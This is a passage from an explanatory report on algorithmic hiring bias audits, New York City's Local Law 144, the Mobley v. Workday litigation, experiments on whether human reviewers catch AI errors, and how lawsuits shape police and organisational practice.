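where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. In this example z is 2.9. If five of ten men and three of ten women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.6 but z would be only 0.9, so the gap could easily be luck.

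A screening tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still pass far fewer women than men. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but 900 more women would have passed at the men's rate. The rule also doesn't measure whether the software picks good workers, so a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1.

Averages can hide bias too. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the pymetrics study by its researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

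| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooling positions also hid disparities in pymetrics's real results. Across all positions, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had published a pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The true figures may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and Bommasani and colleagues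 left out positions with too few who did.

Pymetrics knew about the risk of bias and tried to remove it from every model. Anyone who relied on its pooled figures would have concluded that it had succeeded. The study doesn't prove that pymetrics or its clients broke the law, since an employer can defend an unequal result if the test serves a real business need. The legal standard has also become less secure. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against liability for disparate impact, which means unequal results, whether or not anyone intended them.

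### What New York City requires

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

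The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. It also doesn't cover age or disability. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance lets a supplier pool data from several employers and appears to merge different jobs in its sample calculation. An employer could therefore comply by publishing the kind of average that hid the disparities at pymetrics.

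*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students may also have missed some documents, but a real applicant would probably have missed them too.

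### Why exemption looks like non-compliance

Those numbers can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because it applies only if software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies buy the same tool, one that gives the score the most weight needs an audit, while one that says it gives the score and the CV equal weight does not. Nobody outside can see how either company weighs the score.

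Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. The 18 audits would suggest a compliance rate of 90% if only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer in the study posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

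Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors told the researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for failing to comply at $547,500 a year, whereas a published disparity could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. The law was meant to make errors visible, but it gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to hide them, which is also McGregor's problem with incident records.

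### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for complaints, which few applicants can make. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

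The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. These companies had published something, so they were probably among the more careful. Neither review shows what was happening at companies that had published nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because the law makes such evidence hard to obtain. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate all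 the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Most of what it accepted was single-loop learning, because it did not address whether relying on complaints can work for this law.

In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to enforce the law more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff. Levine took over after the department had answered the Comptroller, so he could revisit the recommendations it rejected. More inspectors would help most if they asked employers how they use the software's scores, since that determines which employers are exempt.

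### When employers share a supplier

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, although most of them rent their software from a supplier that serves many others. A fault in the supplier's product can repeat at every employer that uses it.

Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If all ten use one system that makes the same mistakes, the same 100 people are shut out of all ten jobs. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a given applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. About 650 people would be wrongly rejected at least once, but almost certainly none of them would be rejected by all ten employers.

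Each employer wrongly rejects 100 people in both cases, so even an employer that measured its own error rate perfectly would see no difference. Only someone with data from several employers could detect this harm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this kind of shared dependence, known as algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. Some of the researchers behind the pymetrics study argued in 2022 that it would tend to give the same people the same result everywhere, and they used the pymetrics data to check. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with the roughly one in 6,000 expected if decisions were independent. These comparisons are crude because rejection rates varied between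 positions, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce.

The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, so someone who applied to two companies with the same model could get identical scores. More often, companies used different models that drew on the same game results. Pymetrics stored and reused these results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect a person's applications for almost a year.

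Not all of these rejections were mistakes. Ten good recruiters working separately would also tend to turn down the same weak candidate, and the researchers had no measure of the applicants' ability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of blanket rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree. The contrast therefore can't show how much of the pattern at pymetrics came from sharing a supplier.

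*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm must shut anyone out. If nine firms with one job each share a ranking of ten candidates, they can take turns hiring the best candidate still available. The first firm passes over the second-ranked candidate, but the second firm hires that person. Only the lowest-ranked candidate goes without a job, and someone would have to under any ranking. On this view, sharing an algorithm changes who misses out but not how many do. A shared algorithm is still a worry if it ranks a whole racial group near the bottom.

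The argument works for firms that rank candidates and work down the list until they fill their jobs. It works less well for a fixed pass mark like pymetrics's, because an applicant who scores 0.45 still falls below it when others find work elsewhere. An employer that ran short of candidates could lower the mark, but one with 1,400 recommended applicants has no need to.

Applying to more jobs helps, up to a point. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected with those they had already sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

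### Do old biases return in new products?

Researchers have long tested human recruiters for bias by sending out similar CVs under different names. Kline and colleagues did this and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. The same method suits the language models that can now read and rank CVs. A tester can submit one CV thousands of times, changing only the name, and compare the scores without taking up any recruiter's time.

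A model that passes this test may still be biased. Bommasani and colleagues cite research published in *Nature* in 2024 in which language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Removing names would not have prevented this. The finding shows that testers should vary dialect as well as names, though it doesn't show how biased the much newer models that employers can buy in 2026 are. Pymetrics's models give stronger reason for concern about new products, because they used no names or CVs and still produced unequal results in many positions.

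Name tests and impact ratios can give different results. Suppose a model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and people with disabilities have more of them. Changing an applicant's name would not change the score, but an impact ratio for disability would reveal the effect. Conversely, a model that marked down Black-sounding names could still pass the four-fifths rule if the Black applicants for that job were better qualified than the others. An employer needs both tests, but Local Law 144 requires only impact ratios. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that regulations are often vague about what it means to audit an AI system.

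Changing supplier may not remove an inherited bias. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if they share training data or an underlying model. Two hiring products built on the same language model could make many of the same mistakes.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American legal test of a supplier's responsibility began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had handed part of their hiring to it. He doesn't claim that Workday was his prospective employer.

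In July 2024 the court let the case continue on that basis. It reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, the software did more than apply employers' criteria and was "participating in the decision-making process". In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, in which people opt in to a shared claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that this stage requires little more than plausible allegations. In June 2026 Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a sign of disability. She allowed claims under California law as well, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there.

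Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its technology uses only job qualifications and that it tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups. The first claim doesn't rule out discrimination, because a tool can treat groups unequally without using their race or age, as the pymetrics results show.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class actions on race, sex, age and disability. Its arguments appear in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses which features to switch on and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who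 joined the collective.

In its defence, Workday notes that the plaintiffs describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But applicants see only rejection or silence, so their accounts would be the same even if the features had changed who was rejected. Comparing rejection rates by age at the two sets of employers would be a better test. According to Workday, the data from the case don't include applicants' ages, and the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation.

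Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday is liable. The rulings so far establish only that applicants can sue a supplier as an employer's agent if the supplier plausibly took over part of the hiring.

If that theory succeeds at trial, a supplier could have to pay for harm to applicants at all its customers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If Workday wins on the ground that only employers make decisions, applicants would have to find out which employers had switched the software on, then sue each one separately.

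## Experiments on whether human review catches AI errors

After an automated system causes harm, organisations usually promise that a person will check its output. Australia's government has promised this for the unemployment penalties it has not yet restarted, and a police policy that calls a face match "only a lead" depends on a detective testing the match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites two EU laws that rely on the same safeguard. Article 22 of the data protection law provides for human intervention in some automated decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

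Rules that require human review prevent repeated harms only if the reviewers notice errors. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. Researchers can measure how well people catch errors by planting some in a system's advice and counting how many the reviewers miss.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

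Reviewers with automation bias accept a machine's suggestion too readily, whatever it is, so they let through all kinds of system error. In selective adherence, people follow advice that fits what they already believe and discount the rest. They therefore miss errors that match their prejudices and reject correct advice that contradicts them.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested in the Netherlands whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, and whether stereotypes affect which predictions they follow. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a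 negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this is a rare sign of officials learning from a failure elsewhere in government. The experiment doesn't show how long the alertness lasts, and the officials may instead have guessed what the survey was about.

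*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers followed its recommendations selectively, trusting and following those that agreed with their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers may reject a bad recommendation, but they may also reject a good one that would have corrected their own bias.

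People also defer to other people. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Seeing an earlier decision about a pair swayed the volunteers' ratings, and it made no difference whether they believed a computer or a person had made it. A second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may therefore add little. In Detroit, a second analyst and a manager both confirmed the match that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest. For some biometric systems, the AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately, with exceptions for police. On this evidence, "separately" should mean that neither person sees the other's answer.

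### Checking a face match

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether each of 78 pairs of photos showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The system was wrong about six pairs, and participants knew its accuracy in advance.

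| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before seeing the system's answer | 65.3% |
| People after seeing it | 78.9% |
| System alone | 92.3% |

Participants did better with the system's help, but they still made nearly three times as many errors as the system would have made alone. They switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right, and 138 times they gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one. They switched most often when they had been guessing. They also kept many wrong answers after seeing the right one, so automation bias was only part of the problem.

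The effect of time pressure was less certain. When the system was wrong, its advice cut people's accuracy by 44% if they had two seconds to look and by 31% if they had ten, but the system was wrong on only two pairs at each speed, so the difference could be due to chance. The design also made the reviewers' task harder, because the photos disappeared before the system's answer appeared and anyone who disagreed with it could not look again.

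The participants were members of the public, but this matters less here than it might elsewhere. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that passport officers and supermarket cashiers were no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces. Specialist facial examiners do much better.

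### Screening job applicants with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring software. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified: two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in real language models or reversed it. After exclusions, they had data from 528 people and 1,526 rounds.

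Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. For well-paid jobs, they favoured White candidates at these rates:

| AI advice | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
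| Complete bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Complete bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted complete bias only slightly. They followed the advice whichever way it was biased, which looks more like automation bias than selective adherence. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices to match. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience made no detectable difference.

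However, following the advice was not obviously a mistake in any single round, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and a recommendation was a harmless way to break a tie. The harm came from the pattern across rounds, and each participant saw only three rounds with advice. A recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time has the same difficulty, because the software's bias may be visible only to someone who compares results across many vacancies. Some participants were also careless, and the researchers discarded 15% of the original rounds because people had chosen the unqualified candidate.

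Wilson and colleagues also tried a remedy in which some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before reading the CVs. This seemed to shift choices by about 13 percentage points away from the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Wrong advice also misled clinicians, who have far more relevant training than the participants in the face and hiring experiments. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians judged 73% of the possible causes correctly. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

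Some clinicians also saw an explanation marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that these explanations clearly showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with explanations. This was about two points less than the fall without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Regulators had hoped that explanations would help doctors catch faulty models.

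Training in AI doesn't reliably protect doctors from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their score includes the three cases with sound advice, so the gap on the other three was probably larger. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because the errors were planted, the trial measured the doctors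 more than ChatGPT-4o, which makes more mistakes than newer models.

Experience in the task helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so they still got more than half wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, also found that more training protected reviewers.

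### How far the results carry over

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled research on oversight mostly uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The participants knew that no patient would die and no applicant would lose a job. A detective or doctor who faces real consequences may check more carefully, so the experiments may make review look worse than it is.

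Other features of these experiments make human review look better. The sessions were short, so reviewers didn't have to stay alert through months of routine approvals, and they had no supervisor asking about a backlog. The planted errors were also common. The system was wrong on 8% of the face pairs and 30% of the later mammograms, and half the chatbot's cases contained errors. Users would soon stop trusting a system that failed this often in daily use.

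None of the experiments used the caseworkers who ran Robodebt or the detectives who arrested Woodruff, and a percentage from a written case can't be used to predict how many errors a particular agency would miss. But volunteers, people playing recruiters, and doctors all let many errors through, on different tasks. An agency that relies on review therefore needs evidence that its own reviewers do better.

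### Why review weakens as systems improve

People are more likely to miss things that they rarely see. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only one pair in ten was. People who review the output of an accurate AI system also see few errors.

Reviewers' work also becomes less productive. If a system errs at rate e and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the reviewer must read 1 ÷ (e × c) cases for each error caught. If one case in 1,000 contains an error and the reviewer catches half the errors, that is 2,000 cases, or more than eight working days at two minutes each. A manager who needs to save money will find this review hard to justify, even if the error it catches would have ruined somebody.

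Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, review reduces the total number of errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs. For 10,000 decisions, the results are:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review | Cases read per error caught |
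|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 | 2,000 |

The same reviewer helps when the system is poor but does harm once the system's error rate falls below about 2%. The table overstates how well the reviewer of the best system performs, because it assumes that people catch half the errors however rare they become.

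An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. Medicine may be approaching this point for some tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

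That argument concerns average accuracy and treats all errors as equal, but in a benefits agency some errors do more harm than others. If officials review only decisions to stop a payment, their mistakes let some people receive money for a few weeks too long, while the errors they catch would have left others unable to pay their rent. Review can then be worthwhile even if it increases total errors.

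An organisation can also have reviewers check only the decisions that the system scores as doubtful. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 10,000 decisions, and five of them are among the 200 it scores as doubtful. A reviewer who reads those 200 and catches half the errors among them reads 80 cases for each error caught. But nobody reviews the other five errors, because the system did not score them as doubtful. This kind of review would have missed Robodebt's false debts, because the system calculated each one as an exact figure.

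Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation makes systems harder to oversee, notably because people lose skill when they stop doing the work. The experienced radiologists in the mammogram study learned to read scans without AI, but future radiologists may not.

### The argument against relying on human oversight

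In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He says the requirement itself also causes harm, because it makes flawed tools seem safe enough to adopt and shifts blame for errors from the agency and the developer to the employee who approved the output.

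Madeleine Clare Elish had already called this shift of blame the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The Florida sheriff's office that ran the search in Robert Dillon's case took this position when it blamed only the arresting officer. Workday also argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, and UnitedHealth argues that its algorithm does not make coverage decisions. Any of them may be right about who made the final decision, but if the reviewer predictably follows the software, the software has largely determined the result. In the incentive formula, having a person sign off can lower d, the share of harms that the organisation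 pays for, without lowering the number of harms.

Under Green's proposal, before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and the public would have a chance to object. This would be slower than adding an approval step, and some people would never get tools that could help them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme and automatic benefit cancellations showed that removing people is not safe either. Besides looking for errors, an official with discretion may decide that a penalty would be unfair even when the software's facts are correct.

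### When review has worked

One of the best examples of human review catching AI errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff were deciding actual cases, and besides the score they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records.

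The payroll check in HMRC's pilot worked for a similar reason, because it gave staff information that the airline data lacked. By contrast, participants in the face-matching experiment had only their memory of two photos, and a lineup witness who compares a suspect with the same footage the software used adds no new information.

An organisation can combine a person's judgement with a system's without asking the person to evaluate the system's answer. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining separate human and algorithmic decisions was more accurate than either alone. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, a person is wrong in 20%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1%. The organisation could send every disagreement to a third person, but that would be 23% of all cases. Mueller and colleagues point out that the same pairs tend to be difficult for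 both people and facial recognition systems, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

Some reviewers are much better than others. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that the average participant with AI help did worse than the AI alone, but a skilled subgroup did better than the AI. Employers could select reviewers for this ability, but job titles and years of service don't guarantee it.

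Employers have to test reviewers to find out who can catch AI errors. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control and calls for direct evaluation of its timing, its effectiveness and the ways it fails. It lists workload, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps as factors that can weaken review. A benefits agency could add cases with known errors to its caseworkers' queues, without affecting any real claimant, and count how many of the errors they caught. It could then repeat the test during its busiest month, when reviewers have the least time.

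A reviewer who catches an error also needs the power to act on it. The Detroit detective who realised that Woodruff was the wrong woman had no authority to withdraw the warrant.

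## Whether lawsuits and insurance change what organisations do

Reviewers who miss an error rarely bear its cost, and often the organisation that employs them doesn't either. Lawsuits are supposed to change that by making the organisation pay. For a lawsuit to prevent the next harm, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody discovers the harm.
2. Somebody traces it to the organisation responsible.
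3. The victim takes it to court.
4. The cost falls on people who can change the practice.
5. Those people study the case and learn what went wrong.

Most harms never reach a court, even when the victim knows about the injury. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight filed a claim. Most of the claims filed concerned care that the study's reviewers did not consider negligent. A rejected job applicant or a person arrested after an undisclosed facial recognition search has less evidence than those patients had. Collective actions such as Mobley v. Workday can help because they combine claims that would be too small or too hard to prove alone.

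An organisation may learn from the evidence a lawsuit uncovers even if it pays nothing. Paying heavily doesn't guarantee that it learns to prevent the harm, because it may respond only by improving its legal defence.

### Who pays for police misconduct

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied both questions for American police. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), she collected records from 44 of the country's largest law enforcement agencies and 37 smaller ones, and found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases. At that rate, officers would pay an average of $60 towards a $300,000 settlement.

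The police department may not feel the cost either. For *How Governments Pay*, Schwartz looked at budgets in 100 jurisdictions and found that about half of the agencies contributed something towards the lawsuits against them. But contributing doesn't always leave a department with less to spend on other things. If a city adds $2 million to the police budget for lawsuits and covers any shortfall, the department pays every settlement from its own budget and loses nothing when the bill rises. It would have a financial reason to prevent harm if it could keep whatever it didn't spend on lawsuits.

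Small agencies can be more exposed, even when they pay nothing directly, because many buy liability insurance. An insurer can threaten such an agency's existence by raising its premiums or withdrawing cover.

These findings weaken the argument that the expense of lawsuits deters harm, but they don't refute it. Lawsuits also take up officials' time and bring bad publicity, and a mayor who has to find the money can put pressure on a police chief. Whether that pressure leads to a safer practice depends on whether anyone knows which practice caused the harm.

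### What police learn from lawsuits

Many police departments don't know how much lawsuits involving them cost. Schwartz asked 140 agencies, including 70 of the biggest, about misconduct cases. According to Marketplace's *Police don't ask* (2015), 18 of the largest cities and counties replied that no government office had records of what they spent on lawsuits involving police. Without those records, a city can't tell whether a reform has saved it money.

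Schwartz's *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* finds that some departments deliberately ignore what lawsuits reveal, while others try to collect the information but fail because of technical faults, staff mistakes or sabotage by employees. But agencies with working systems for collecting it have used them to make future harm less likely.

Lawsuits are a poor source of statistics about misconduct. Schwartz (2012), in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits*, notes that they cover few incidents, that each side presents the facts in its own favour, and that a case may end years after the event. The departments in that study made better use of lawsuits by gathering information at every stage of a case, comparing it with their other records and asking independent auditors to look for patterns. A department that waits for the verdict may learn about a bad practice years late, even though the initial complaint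 described what the plaintiff thought went wrong.

Randall Johnson (2013) tested whether collecting lawsuit data makes a difference. He compared the number of officers with the number of published misconduct cases at 26 agencies, 10,044 cases in all. Departments that consistently gathered the data did no better than the others.

This is evidence against the idea that keeping records is enough, but weaker evidence against learning from lawsuits, because a department can collect data without acting on them. Most lawsuits settle without a published decision, so published cases are a small and unusual sample. Departments may have started collecting data because they had many lawsuits, in which case they could improve and still look no better than average. A stronger test would follow each department before and after it began to study its cases.

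### When a city is liable

American employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, but under federal civil rights law a city is not liable merely because it employs the person responsible. Since the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in Monell v. Department of Social Services, a plaintiff has had to show that the city itself caused the violation. A federal court in Nevada restated the test in Miller v. Nye County, saying that the violation must result from the local government's policy, practice or custom, or that a senior decision-maker must have ordered or approved it.

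Poor training can count as a policy, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. Plaintiffs usually prove this with a pattern of similar violations that should have alerted the city. One incident is occasionally enough if the need for training was obvious. The first victims of a new technology find it hard to sue the city because no pattern exists yet. Qualified immunity may also protect the officer.

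A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, tests these rules on facial recognition. In September 2023 the Peppermill casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a driving licence with his photo. A police officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the licensing department. The officer phoned a sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Killinger says he spent several hours in handcuffs.

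Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later accepted full responsibility under oath and agreed that a match needed corroboration, which he did not have. But he also said that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses, and that he may have made hundreds of such arrests. The department had no policy on the technology. Court filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers thought the casino's software so reliable that they asked for its help identifying suspects.

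That testimony matters more to the case against the city than to the case against the officer. A single officer's misunderstanding of the software would be his own mistake, but if officers routinely made arrests this way and the city never trained them, a jury could hold the city responsible for the custom or the failure to train. In late March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant, but she did not decide whether the training was inadequate. His allegation that Reno's police made thousands of unlawful arrests is also unproven.

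The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, backed Killinger's lawsuit in September, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). Burt's October article, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, says the city's liability depends on the issue of training.

Killinger must also show that the arrest violated the constitution. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Nevada, ruled for the Las Vegas police in a case where an officer briefly kept a man in handcuffs at a casino. The officer had not violated the man's rights, so the department could not be liable for causing a violation. Qualified immunity for the officer in Killinger's case would not protect the city, because immunity doesn't make an arrest lawful.

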